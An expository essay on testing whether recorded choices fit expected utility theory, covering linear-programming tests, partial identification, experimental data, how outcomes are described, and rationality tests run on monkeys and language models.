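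For the first two choices in the table, the closest point is about (−0.080, 0.017, 0.064). If we rescale it so that 0 dollars has a utility of 0 and 100 dollars has a utility of 1, then 50 dollars has a utility of 0.675, halfway between the two bounds.

### Strong independence

Fishburn's condition is easy to compute with, but it doesn't look much like a principle of rational choice. Shapiro (1977), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Expected Utility Maximization*, objects that conditions derived in this way are "almost a restatement" of the hypothesis that the agent maximises expected utility, and so give no independent reason to accept it. His objection concerned cases where the observer doesn't know the agent's probabilities, but it applies here too. The random device gives an independent reason, at least to someone who already accepts independence and treats a two-stage lottery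 as a single draw.

Lim and Strzalecki instead restate the condition as a stronger form of the independence axiom. *Strong independence* says that if the agent chooses p₁ over q₁, and

p₂ − q₂ = λ(p₁ − q₁) for some λ > 0,

then it also chooses p₂ over q₂. The axiom compares the differences directly and doesn't ask whether some third lottery turns one pair into the other. The Allais record violates it with λ = 1, since A − B equals C − D and the agent chose A but not C.

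Strong independence also covers cases with λ below 1 that the ordinary axiom misses. Suppose the second Allais question offers a 5.5% chance of 100 million against a 5% chance of 500 million. The difference between these lotteries is half the difference between A and B. But mixing A and B evenly with a third lottery would produce them only if the third lottery had a −89% chance of 100 million, which is impossible, so the ordinary axiom doesn't apply.

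For records in which the conflict involves more than two choices, there is a *k-choice version*. If the agent chooses p₁ over q₁, p₂ over q₂ and so on up to pₖ₋₁ over qₖ₋₁, and

pₖ − qₖ = λ₁(p₁ − q₁) + … + λₖ₋₁(pₖ₋₁ − qₖ₋₁), with no λ negative,

then it also chooses pₖ over qₖ. In the example, the difference between a 50% chance of 50 dollars and a 28% chance of 100 is (−0.22, 0.5, −0.28), which is 0.6333 times the first recorded difference plus 0.1333 times the second. So the first two choices require the agent to take the 50% chance of 50 dollars, and its third choice was the opposite.

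A record of n choices fits expected utility if and only if it satisfies the n-choice version. If the record involves only m outcomes and m is smaller than n, checking the m-choice version is enough. For example, if a record of a thousand choices involves only three outcomes and doesn't fit, an observer can always find three or fewer choices in it that conflict.

### Finding the utilities by linear programming

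Checking strong independence directly is slow, because the observer has to consider the choices in every order and in both directions. For n choices there are 2ⁿ·n! arrangements, or about 3.7 billion for ten choices. Looking for the utility function itself is much faster.

A utility function fits the record if, for every choice, it gives the chosen lottery a higher expected utility than the rejected one. Each choice therefore sets an inequality that is linear in the unknown utilities, and the observer can test them together with a *linear programme*, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The observer restricts the utilities to the range from 0 to 1 and finds the largest margin s such that every chosen lottery's expected utility exceeds the rejected one's by at least s. This margin is never negative, because giving all outcomes the same utility achieves a margin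 of 0. Some utility function fits the record exactly when the largest margin is positive.

For the first two choices in the example, the best margin is 0.075, again with a utility of 0.675 for 50 dollars. With the third choice added, the best margin is 0.

Lim and Strzalecki note that known algorithms solve the programme in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the record. For the algorithm they cite, the bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the number of choices. A second linear programme searches for Fishburn's weights. Exactly one of the two searches succeeds, so the observer gets either a utility function or a set of weights, and anyone can check the result with a little arithmetic.

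### What a fit leaves undetermined

The linear programme returns a utility of 0.675 for 50 dollars, but any other number between 0.6 and 0.75 fits the first two choices equally well. The programme returns the midpoint because it maximises the margin. An observer who took 0.675 to be the agent's utility would predict that the agent prefers 50 dollars to a 67% chance of 100, and nothing in the record supports this prediction.

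The record does support predictions on which all fitting utility functions agree.

| New pair | Expected utilities as u(50) goes from 0.6 to 0.75 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 50, or 28% chance of 100 | 0.30 to 0.375, against 0.28 | The chance of 50 |
| 10% chance of 50, or 8% chance of 100 | 0.06 to 0.075, against 0.08 | The chance of 100 |
| 50 dollars, or a 70% chance of 100 | 0.60 to 0.75, against 0.70 | None |
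| Coin flip between 50 dollars and a 60% chance of 100, or an 80% chance of 50 with a 10% chance of 100 | 0.60 to 0.675, against 0.58 to 0.70 | None |

In the last pair, the coin flip has the higher expected utility when 50 dollars has a utility below two thirds. To find out whether she can predict the choice from a new pair, the observer adds each possible answer to the record in turn and reruns the linear programme. If a utility function fits the record with only one of the answers, she can predict that answer. An agent could also use its own past choices in this way to make new ones.

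Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that the evidence narrows down the utilities without determining them exactly. Asking for a choice between 50 dollars and a 67.5% chance of 100 would halve the range, and ten well-chosen questions would reduce it to a width of about 0.00015. But no finite number of strict choices reduces it to a single point. As Shapiro observes, if the chosen lotteries all have strictly higher expected utilities than the rejected ones, a small enough change in the utilities leaves them all higher. The observer can therefore estimate the indifference probability of exactly 0.7 in the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof more and more closely, but can't determine it exactly.

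When there are several intermediate prizes, their possible utilities also depend on one another. Suppose a fourth prize of 80 dollars is added, and the agent chooses 50 dollars for sure over an 80% chance of 80 dollars. Then u(50) must be greater than 0.8u(80). If u(50) is 0.74, u(80) can be as high as 0.92, but if u(50) is 0.61, u(80) must be below 0.7625. Reporting a separate range for each prize would omit this dependence.

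### Why no finite record can refute continuity

The earlier example of a ranking without continuity was an agent that prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of paying nothing, and looks at the chance of 100 dollars only to break ties. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) examines the general form, in which an agent has several utility functions in order of priority. The agent compares two lotteries by their expected utilities on the first function, turns to the second only if they tie on the first, and so on. In the example, the first function assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 1 to 0, 50 and 100 dollars, and the second assigns them 0, 0 and 1.

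A finite record of strict choices by this kind of agent always passes Fishburn's test. In any weighted average of the differences, only the choices with positive weight matter. Some utility function on the agent's list is the first on which at least one of these choices isn't a tie. On this function, no chosen lottery has a lower expected utility than the rejected one, because the two tie on all earlier functions and the agent would otherwise have chosen the other lottery. At least one chosen lottery has a higher expected utility, so the weighted average has a positive value on this function and can't be zero. Since this is true of every weighted average, an ordinary utility function fits the record.

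An observer can easily construct such a function by adding a small multiple of the second utility function to the first. The utilities of 0.96 and 0.995 for 50 dollars, which reproduced this agent's choices on grids of 5% and 1%, come from such sums, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When two options aren't tied on the first function, the chosen one has a higher utility on it, and in any finite record there is a smallest such difference. The multiple of the second function is small enough if it changes every comparison by less than that difference.

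With infinitely many questions, there may be no smallest advantage. If the agent chose 50 dollars over every less-than-certain chance of 100 dollars, but chose 100 dollars for sure over 50, no utility function would fit. Fishburn's condition would still hold, because the averages of the differences come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. In *Thresholds*, Fishburn gives a separation theorem for infinite systems of inequalities like this one. The theorem needs an extra "Archimedean" requirement, the counterpart of continuity.

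*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) mentions in passing that continuity conditions "have no content for finite collections of options". The random device argument, which shows that an agent whose record fits no utility function would prefer a lottery to itself, uses consistency and independence but not continuity. So a violation of continuity cannot explain why no utility function fits. The observer has to conclude that the agent violates consistency or independence, or that at least one of its choices did not reflect a strict preference.

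### What to do about ties

The last of these possibilities causes difficulty because an agent that is indifferent between two options may still have to take one. Suppose an agent finds 50 dollars as good as a 70% chance of 100 dollars, and takes the 50 dollars. Later it takes a 35% chance of 100 dollars over a 50% chance of 50 dollars, which it also finds equally good. If we read these choices as strict preferences, the utility of 50 dollars must be both above and below 0.7. No utility function can then fit the record, even though the agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms.

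Lim and Strzalecki read every choice as strict, meaning that the agent prefers the chosen lottery to the rejected one. If a choice showed only that the chosen lottery is at least as good, every record would fit, because a utility function that gives all outcomes the same utility makes the agent indifferent between all lotteries, and an indifferent agent may choose anything.

The observer can partly avoid the problem by assuming that more money is strictly better, which excludes constant utility functions. On the weaker reading, the three choices in the example still conflict, because they require u(50) to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.56. But the Allais choices no longer conflict, because if 100 million has 10/11 the utility of 500 million, the agent is indifferent in both questions and may choose A and D. This seems a poor explanation of people who feel strongly about both choices, but their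 choices alone don't rule it out.

Most experiments force a choice, but the observer can also let the agent answer "either". That answer gives an equation instead of an inequality. If the agent gives it when offered 50 dollars or a 70% chance of 100, the utility of 50 dollars is exactly 0.7. Such answers still can't refute continuity, because an agent with several utility functions in order of priority is indifferent only when two lotteries tie on all of them, and then they also tie on the combined function. The drawback is that an agent that answers "either" to every question fits trivially.

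### Purchases when the probabilities are unknown

Outside the laboratory, people are rarely told the probabilities of the outcomes they choose between. When they buy insurance or shares, or place bets, they have to judge the probabilities for themselves. The observer then has to find both the agent's utilities and the probabilities it assigns to events. Expected utility multiplies the two, so the inequalities are no longer linear.

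Shapiro gives a small example. A ticket pays one prize if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and the coin may be biased. The prizes are x, y and v, and the agent makes three choices:

- x on heads and y on tails, over v on heads and x on tails
- v on heads and y on tails, over y on heads and x on tails
- x on heads and y on tails, over y on heads and x on tails

These choices fit an agent who prefers x to y and thinks tails less than half as likely as heads. They also fit an agent who prefers y to x and thinks tails more likely than heads, but they fit nothing in between. When the probabilities are known, the utilities that fit always form one connected region, so an observer can move gradually from any one of them to any other through utilities that also fit. Here, where the probabilities are unknown, the observer has two separate explanations that disagree about which prize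 the agent prefers.

Echenique and Saito solve the problem for purchases at varying prices in *Savage in the Market* (2015). A buyer spends a budget on claims, each of which pays one dollar if a particular state of the world occurs, such as rain or sun. The observer sees the prices and purchases each time, and asks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money explain all the purchases. They require the utility function to be *concave*, which means that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, as on Bernoulli's curve.

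Suppose a buyer makes two purchases.

| Purchase | Price of rain claims | Price of sun claims | Rain claims bought | Sun claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 20 | 21 |

Both times the buyer gets slightly more of the more expensive claim. Someone who maximises expected utility buys claims until the last dollar spent on each adds the same expected utility. In the first purchase, rain claims cost twice as much, so an extra rain claim must add twice as much expected utility as an extra sun claim. The buyer already has more money if it rains than if it is sunny, so another dollar is worth no more to them in rain than in sun. They must therefore think rain is at least twice as likely as sun. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that they think sun is at least twice as likely as rain.

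The purchases are consistent in the ordinary sense. The second combination would have cost 61 at the first prices, and the buyer had only 17 to spend, so the buyer never turned it down. The purchases also fit a theory in which the utility of money depends on the weather. They conflict only with the assumption that the buyer has fixed probabilities and values money the same way in both states.

Echenique and Saito's axiom generalises this argument. It applies to every list of pairs of amounts that the buyer bought, with the larger amount in each pair on the left and the smaller on the right. An amount may appear more than once, but each state must appear equally often on the left and on the right, and so must each purchase. When the price on the left of each pair is divided by the price on the right, the product of the results must not exceed 1. In the example, the pairs are 6 and 5 from the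 first purchase and 21 and 20 from the second, and the product is 2 × 2 = 4, which violates the axiom. Because each state and each purchase appears equally often on both sides, the unknown probabilities cancel out, as does the value of an extra dollar of income at each purchase, leaving only prices and the shape of the utility function. Echenique and Saito prove that a record of purchases fits if and only if it satisfies the axiom, and that an efficient algorithm can check whether it does.

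The test is stricter when the probabilities are known. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, divide each price by the probability of its state and derive a similar condition on the resulting ratios. Within a single purchase, the buyer must buy more claims on states where the ratio is lower. If a fair coin replaced the weather, the first purchase in the table would fail by itself, because the buyer gets more of a claim that costs twice as much and is no more likely to pay.

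A buyer with 21 claims on one state and 20 on the other seems only slightly inconsistent. Andrews, who proposes tests of this kind for language models, suggests a measure of how close a record comes to satisfying the axiom. It counts one amount as larger than another only if the first is still larger after being multiplied by a fraction e. The score is the largest e at which the record satisfies the axiom, so a perfect fit scores 1. The two purchases score 20/21, or about 0.95.

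### Choice frequencies

Experimenters often publish only the share of people who chose each option. These shares can fit expected utility even if people have different utility functions. Lim and Strzalecki ask when some distribution of utility functions in the population would produce the published shares, leaving aside ties and sampling error. Strong independence then requires that if the difference between the lotteries in one pair is a positive multiple of the difference in another, the same share of people choose the first lottery in both pairs. In the Allais questions, the share who choose A over B must equal the share who choose C over D, because a person who maximises expected utility chooses A if and only if they choose C.

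With three questions, the share of people making each choice only has to stay within limits. Suppose 70% of people take 50 dollars over a 60% chance of 100, and 80% take a 75% chance of 100 over 50 dollars. At least 50% of people must have made both choices. They must also take a 50% chance of 50 dollars over a 28% chance of 100, so the share making this third choice can't be below 50%. In general, the third share must be at least the sum of the first two minus 1, and at most their sum.

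Such conditions are sufficient for up to four questions but not for five or more. For longer records, the observer lists every pattern of answers that a single utility function can produce and checks whether the observed shares are a weighted average of these patterns. The list contains up to 2ⁿ patterns for n questions, so this test can take far longer than the one for an individual's choices.

Shares can also differ because people make mistakes. Suppose everyone assigns prizes of 0, 3 and 4 utilities of 0, 3 and 4, but makes random errors in judging each lottery. An 80% chance of 4 has an expected utility 0.2 higher than 3 for sure, while a 20% chance of 4 has an expected utility only 0.05 higher than a 25% chance of 3. Random errors lead people to choose the worse lottery more often when the difference is smaller, so the shares differ even though everyone has the same utility function.

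Lim and Strzalecki avoid this confusion by replacing the 80% chance of 4 in the first question with a lottery that gives a 20% chance of 4, a 75% chance of 3 and a 5% chance of nothing. Its advantage over 3 for sure is also 0.05. The differences in probability are now the same in both questions, as they are in the Allais choices, so random errors of the same size affect both shares equally. If the shares differ by more than sampling error can explain, the result rules out expected utility with errors of this kind. Equal shares are weaker evidence, because people who don't maximise expected utility may happen to answer these two questions as if they did.

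## When does a successful fit tell the observer anything?

Suppose an observer asks ten questions about lotteries over 0, 50 and 100 dollars, and the agent makes a strict choice each time. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible records. If more money is better, we can set the utility of 0 dollars to 0 and of 100 dollars to 1, which leaves only the utility of 50 dollars unknown. As that utility rises from 0 to 1, the choice with the higher expected utility changes at most once per question. Ten changes divide the range into at most 11 intervals, so at most 11 of the 1,024 records fit expected utility. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce one of them at most about 1% of the time.

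A fit would therefore be good evidence that the agent wasn't tossing a coin, but it might not rule out other ways of choosing. Suppose all ten questions offered a choice between 50 dollars for sure and a less than certain chance of 100. The pessimist, who looks only at the worst outcome, would take the 50 dollars every time. His choices would fit expected utility, with a utility of nearly 1 for 50 dollars, even though his preferences violate independence. How much the observer can learn from a fit depends on which kinds of chooser would have failed the test.

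### Prizes that never recur

Many experimenters have a computer draw the lotteries at random to avoid being accused of picking questions that favour one theory, but this can make the test useless. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the prizes come from a continuous distribution, the agent's choices fit expected utility with probability one, whatever the agent chooses and however many questions there are.

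Two draws from a continuous distribution almost never coincide, so no prize appears in more than one lottery. The observer can then give a utility of 1 to every prize in a chosen lottery and 0 to every prize in a rejected one, so each chosen lottery has an expected utility of 1 and each rejected lottery has 0. Lim and Strzalecki's own proof uses strong independence, an axiom that never applies here. The differences between the lotteries have no prizes in common, so no combination of them can equal another.

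For example, suppose an agent takes $3.17 over $41.60, and $5.02 over $88.13. A utility function that assigns 1 to the two small amounts and 0 to the two large ones fits both choices. This fit doesn't help predict the agent's next choice, because some utility function would fit whichever option the agent took.

An observer who assumes that more money is better can rule out such functions, and choices among different prizes can then conflict. Suppose the agent chooses a sure 40 dollars over an even chance of 90 dollars or 1 dollar, and later chooses an even chance of 80 dollars or nothing over a sure 45 dollars. The second question offers a higher sure amount and a worse gamble, so an agent that prefers more money and maximises expected utility can't switch to the gamble. But the Allais choices conflict without any assumption about money, because the same three prizes appear in both questions.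 An experiment with random prizes can't detect this kind of conflict.

### Who could have failed

Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, the largest collection of choices between lotteries, in 2021. Its prizes were drawn at random, but real experiments round their amounts, so prizes can recur and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Lim and Strzalecki therefore checked the data directly. They dropped questions with unknown probabilities, correlated payoffs, feedback or a further lottery as a prize, which left 4,741 people who had answered at least two questions. Each person had answered each of their questions five times, and Lim and Strzalecki treated the option they chose more often as their preference.

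They counted how many people gave answers that did not fit, and how many were asked questions to which some possible set of answers would not have fit.

| Requirement on the utility function | Could have failed | Did fail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – |
| More money is better | 2,035 | 414 | 20% |
| More money is better, and each extra dollar adds no more than the one before | 4,335 | 1,791 | 41% |

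The choices of all 4,741 people fit expected utility when nothing restricts the utility function, but any choices they made would have fit. Even if we assume that more money is better, 2,706 of them could not have failed. Counting these people as successes, rather than excluding them, would lower the failure rate from 20% to 9%.

The number of questions matters too. Of the 3,185 people who answered two questions, 36% could have failed the money requirement and 7% did. Of the 240 who answered four, 61% could have failed and 15% did.

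Some of the 414 may have failed because their answers wavered. When Lim and Strzalecki kept only the questions that a person had answered the same way all five times, 92 of the 1,024 people who could have failed did (9%). The lower rate suggests that unsteady answers caused many of the failures, although each person also had fewer questions on which to fail. The requirement on extra dollars also fails people who enjoy taking risks, even though expected utility allows people to enjoy risk.

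Lim and Strzalecki conclude that if the data can't distinguish expected utility from its rivals, training a machine-learning model on the data won't distinguish them either. This holds for expected utility with no restriction on the utility function. A researcher who assumes that people like money can test the theory more strictly, as the 414 failures show.

### Setting a trap

Even when prizes recur, most questions don't separate expected utility from its rivals. Lim and Strzalecki simulated choosers who follow a version of prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. These choosers weight outcomes by distorted probabilities, so they don't maximise expected utility. Five prizes and five probabilities gave 50 lotteries, 1,225 questions and 749,700 pairs of questions. With distortions taken from an earlier experimental study, the choosers'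 answers fit no increasing utility function on between 293 and 834 of these pairs. A simulated chooser would therefore have passed as an expected-utility maximiser on at least 99.8% of the pairs.

When the simulation drew its lotteries by the method behind choices13k, only two or three records in 749,700 failed. In the actual data, 673 of the 8,796 pairs of answers (about 8%) conflicted. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap is so wide that this kind of distortion can hardly explain most of the human failures, and carelessness seems a more likely cause.

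An experimenter who wants to catch such distortions must look for questions where they matter, as Allais did. Kahneman and Tversky used the two questions from the earlier example of random errors: 3 for sure or an 80% chance of 4, and a 25% chance of 3 or a 20% chance of 4. Someone who maximizes expected utility would answer both the same way, because the second question is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. But 20% of people took the chance of 4 in the first question, and 65% took it in the second. Economists call this pattern the *common ratio effect*.

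As that example showed, random errors alone can produce a weaker version of the effect. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) therefore count a violation only if the majority choice changes. A change from 20% to 65% counts, but one from 20% to 40% does not, since errors alone could have moved the second share towards one half. A survey by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues found the common ratio effect in 78% of 143 experiments. Under the stricter test, 41% of these experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse.

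The result depends heavily on which prizes and probabilities the experimenter uses. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also applied their test to newer experiments by Christina McGranaghan and colleagues, and found the effect and its reverse equally often, at 10% each. Earlier experimenters had concentrated on a narrow range of prizes and probabilities. Outside that range, even people who follow prospect theory often make the choices that expected utility requires. So we can't infer from a high failure rate inside the range how often people violate independence in general, and a low failure rate outside it is weak evidence that they respect it.

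A test of expected utility also loses most of its power if the observer allows the errors in each question to follow any distribution, because a wide range of choice shares is then compatible with the theory.

### Dividing a budget between two states

A choice between two lotteries reveals how the agent ranks one pair, but someone who divides a budget turns down infinitely many alternatives at once, so a record of such decisions can be much harder to fit. In an experiment Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published in 2007, 93 students at Berkeley each divided a budget 50 times between two kinds of claim, one for each of two possible states. A claim paid one token if its state occurred and nothing otherwise, and the prices of the claims varied at random. The states were equally likely for 47 students, and had probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for the other 46.

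Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, developed a test of whether such a record fits expected utility. Suppose a student buys 2 and 4 claims on the two states, then 6 and 1, then 4 and 3. The amounts bought, together with zero, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which form a grid of 36 combinations. Polisson and colleagues prove that the observer only has to compare each purchase with combinations on this grid. If an increasing utility function on the six amounts passes these comparisons, it can be extended to all other amounts, and the whole record fits expected utility. The comparisons are linear in the six utilities, so a linear programme can check whether such a function exists. Unlike Echenique and Saito's axiom for purchases, this method doesn't require a concave utility function. The journal version, published in 2020 under the same title, calls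 the method Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains.

Hardly anyone makes 50 such decisions without a mistake, and only two of the 93 students fit expected utility exactly. Polisson and colleagues therefore measured how close each record came to fitting, using an index the economist Sydney Afriat proposed. The observer shrinks every budget to the same fraction e of its original size, keeps the purchase the student made, and ignores the alternatives that exceed the smaller budget. The *efficiency index* is the largest e at which the record fits.

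In the first purchase of the earlier example, the buyer spent 17 on 6 rain claims at 2 each and 5 sun claims at 1 each. If rain and sun are equally likely, 5 rain claims and 6 sun claims would have given the same lottery for 16, and the buyer could have used the saving to get something strictly better. Once we ignore all alternatives that cost more than 16, some increasing utility function fits the purchase. The index is therefore 16/17, or about 0.94, so this buyer passes at a threshold of 0.90 but fails at 0.95.

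Polisson and colleagues compared expected utility with less demanding theories. The least demanding requires only that some utility function over combinations of claims explains the purchases. A stricter one adds that the student never prefers a *dominated* lottery, meaning one whose alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some amount. *Rank-dependent utility* meets this requirement. It multiplies each outcome's utility by a weight that can depend on whether the outcome is the better or the worse of the two. A cautious student might give the worse outcome a weight of 0.6 when its probability is 0.5. Expected utility is the special case in which the weights equal the probabilities.

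| Theory | Equal probabilities, 0.90 | Equal probabilities, 0.95 | Unequal probabilities, 0.90 | Unequal probabilities, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function over combinations | 38 of 47 | 32 of 47 | 37 of 46 | 29 of 46 |
| The same, with no preference for dominated lotteries | 30 of 47 | 23 of 47 | 33 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 30 of 47 | 23 of 47 | 33 of 46 | 24 of 46 |
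| Expected utility | 30 of 47 | 18 of 47 | 18 of 46 | 12 of 46 |

At the 0.90 threshold, the choices of 48 of the 93 students fit expected utility. Whether this could be luck depends on how often a record would pass by chance. Purely random purchases are too easy a comparison, since they almost never reach 0.90 even for the least demanding theory. Polisson and colleagues instead generated random records that avoided dominated lotteries at the given threshold, and checked how many also fit expected utility. At 0.90, 13% did so with equal probabilities and none with unequal ones. At 0.95, the figures were 1% and 0%.

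Among the students who avoided dominated lotteries at 0.90, all 30 fit expected utility when the probabilities were equal, and 18 of 33 did when the probabilities were unequal. Both shares are far above the rates for random records. These students' choices resemble expected utility in some way beyond a general preference for better lotteries.

With unequal probabilities, 15 of the 46 students (33%, 95% confidence interval 20% to 48%) fit rank-dependent utility but not expected utility at 0.90, while no student did with equal probabilities. Expected utility may fit so well in the equal case partly because the design gives it few chances to fail. For example, a cautious student may buy equal amounts of both claims even when one is slightly cheaper. Rank-dependent utility explains this by the extra weight it puts on the worse outcome, but expected utility can also accommodate it if the utility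 function has a kink at exactly that amount.

Two later experiments used equally likely states. In one, 1,182 Dutch adults made 25 decisions each, and almost 60% scored at least 0.90 on the least demanding theory. About half of those who passed that test at a given threshold also fit expected utility. In the other, 207 students at the University of British Columbia made 22 decisions each, and well over half of those who passed at a given threshold also fit expected utility. Fewer decisions make a fit easier, so the lower scores in the Dutch sample probably reflect the people rather than the test.

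The threshold is a convention, and expected utility theory gives no basis for deciding whether wasting 10% of a budget is a slip or a different preference. The observer can avoid the threshold by measuring how much a student's index falls when the test requires expected utility instead of just any utility function. The median fall was 0.027 with equal probabilities and 0.075 with unequal ones. Andrews notes another defect, that the index can equal 1 for a record that doesn't fit if an alternative costs exactly as much as the budget.

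### What counts as the same outcome

All these tests assume that the observer knows when two outcomes are the same. In the Allais choices, the observer treats "nothing" as one outcome wherever it occurs. But someone who turns down a guaranteed 100 million and then wins nothing may feel much worse than someone who was never offered a guaranteed prize. If "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome, choosing A and D can maximise expected utility.

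Let nothing have a utility of 0 and 500 million a utility of 1. The agent chooses D over C if the utility of 100 million is below 10/11. It chooses A over B if

u(nothing, with regret) < 11u(100m) − 10.

If 100 million has a utility of 0.9, any utility below −0.1 for "nothing, with regret" makes the Allais choices consistent with expected utility. That much regret is plausible, and many people who make these choices would recognise the feeling.

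Such a reply is always available, which is a problem here as it was with the parent's coin toss. The observer could label every outcome with the lottery that produced it, so that "100 million from A" and "100 million from C" become different outcomes. No outcome then appears in more than one lottery, just as with random prizes, so the observer can fit any record by assigning a utility of 1 to every outcome in the chosen lotteries and 0 to every other outcome.

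Apparent violations of transitivity are just as easy to explain away. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a man named Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. These preferences look like a cycle, but Maurice can reply that staying at home instead of visiting Rome is a different outcome from staying at home instead of climbing. Broome argues that if we accept every reply of this kind, the transitivity axiom is empty, because no preferences could violate it.

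Broome proposes that two outcomes should count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason to care about the difference, Maurice has four outcomes and no cycle; otherwise he has three, and his preferences are irrational. Under the same rule, the Allais choices don't violate independence if regret gives the agent a reason to treat one way of winning nothing as worse than another.

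Susan Hurley had made a related argument in *Natural Reasons* (1989). She held that formal requirements of consistency have no force unless there are limits on what a person can intelligibly prefer. These are limits on interpretation, because an observer who takes someone to prefer "100 million from A" to "100 million from C", with no further difference between them, has not made sense of that person. Both philosophers conclude that the axioms must be combined with judgements that are not about consistency.

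Followers of David Hume reject Broome's rule because they deny that reason can forbid anyone to care about a difference. Broome replies that they must then give up the idea that consistency constrains preferences. They might try to count two outcomes as different whenever the agent prefers one to the other, but an observer can't always detect such a preference from choices. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying at home with the mountains available and staying at home without them, because the difference lies in what else is on offer, so the observer would have to rely on what Maurice says he prefers.

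Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a person can care about the overall spread of a gamble's outcomes as well as what each outcome would be like. Adding regret to the outcomes to account for this concern would misdescribe someone who expects to feel none. If she is right, some people's choices violate independence for reasons that no accurate description of the outcomes can include.

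The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the agent to rank all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that always yields "nothing, with regret at having turned down a certain prize". It is hard to say what that option would be, since an agent who chooses nothing for sure hasn't lost a gamble.

A more practical limit for an observer with a finite record is to use each new outcome in more than one question. Suppose she explains the Allais choices with utilities of 0.9 for 100 million and −0.2 for "nothing, with regret". She must then predict that the agent will give up a sure 100 million for a 95% chance of 500 million, because 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.2 is 0.94, which is more than 0.9. If the agent refuses and she keeps 0.9 for 100 million, the utility of "nothing, with regret" has to be below −1. Regret is then a hypothesis that further questions can test. This limit stops the observer from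 inventing a new outcome for every answer that doesn't fit, though it doesn't settle which differences ought to matter.

### Utility over whole histories

The extreme form of redescription treats everything that ever happens, including the agent's own actions, as a single outcome. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this case in a 2018 essay about whether consistent choices imply that an agent pursues goals. For any agent that follows a fixed rule, such as a robot that only twitches, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent always follows the rule and 0 to every other history. Following the rule then guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible, so the robot maximises expected utility in any environment.

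Shah concluded that the axioms alone don't imply that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense. To infer that it does, one has to assume something about what its utility function covers, for instance that the function depends on the state of the world and not on the agent's own movements.

Katja Grace replied in 2021 that consistency arguments can still push agents towards goals. An agent that already cares about some outcomes, but chooses inconsistently among them, does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to become more consistent. This seems right for an agent that already cares about outcomes and can revise its preferences. It doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which doesn't care about any outcomes, so the reply limits Shah's point but doesn't refute it.

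A different response is to compare how much the utility function has to contain with how much behaviour it explains. In the example with probabilities in steps of 5%, the single number 0.7 generates the answers to all 26,565 questions. The utility function over histories has to contain the agent's whole rule, so an observer can't write it down until she knows what the agent will do. However, the axioms don't require a utility function to be short. The observer has to add that preference herself, as part of the ordinary scientific preference for simple explanations.

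### Tests on monkeys and language models

Experimenters have also tested the axioms one at a time on choosers that can't explain their reasons. Simone Ferrari-Toniolo, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported in 2021 a test of continuity in which four rhesus monkeys chose between gambles for juice. For three gambles that a monkey ranked, the experimenters varied a mixture of the best and the worst, looking for proportions at which the monkey chose the mixture as often as the middle gamble. The monkeys' choices complied with the axiom. No finite record of strict choices can refute continuity, but this experiment could have failed if the monkeys had not chosen the mixture more often as the best gamble became more likely.

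Independence held less well. In 2022 Ferrari-Toniolo, Schultz and a colleague reported thousands of choices by three monkeys in Allais and common ratio tests. The monkeys' preference reversed in only 8% of tests, but its strength changed in 46%. The monkeys rarely violated independence under the majority rule that Echenique and Tserenjigmid favour, but often did under a rule that requires equal choice frequencies. Random errors could account for some of the smaller changes, although the experimenters found that a model with distorted probabilities predicted the choices better than expected utility did.

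Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models separately for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence in *Sparks of Rationality*. They asked each completeness question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and counted a different answer as a violation. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with these axioms more often than models that didn't. Instructions to act out an emotion lowered compliance slightly.

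Compliance rates mean little unless they are compared with the rates expected by chance, which are high here. A model that answered at random and never chose "indifferent" would avoid a cycle among three options 75% of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. It would also pass half of the independence tests.

The continuity test has a different weakness, because an agent that violates continuity can pass it. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between 20 dollars for sure and a gamble that paid 30 dollars with a p% chance and 10 dollars otherwise, for 21 values of p from 0 to 100. They expected a model that satisfies continuity to switch only once. The earlier agent that always minimises the chance of the worst outcome violates continuity, but it would also switch only once, when p reached 100. A model that switched back and forth would violate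 transitivity or independence instead.

Their example of an independence question is also easy to pass. The choice is between a 67% chance of 30 dollars and a 67% chance of 20 dollars, with 10 dollars otherwise in both cases. Even someone who makes the Allais choices would take the chance of 30. In both the continuity and the independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A pass therefore shows that the model can follow this instruction, but not what it would prefer without it. In separate tasks with no stated goal, reasoning models still tended to choose the option with the higher average payoff.

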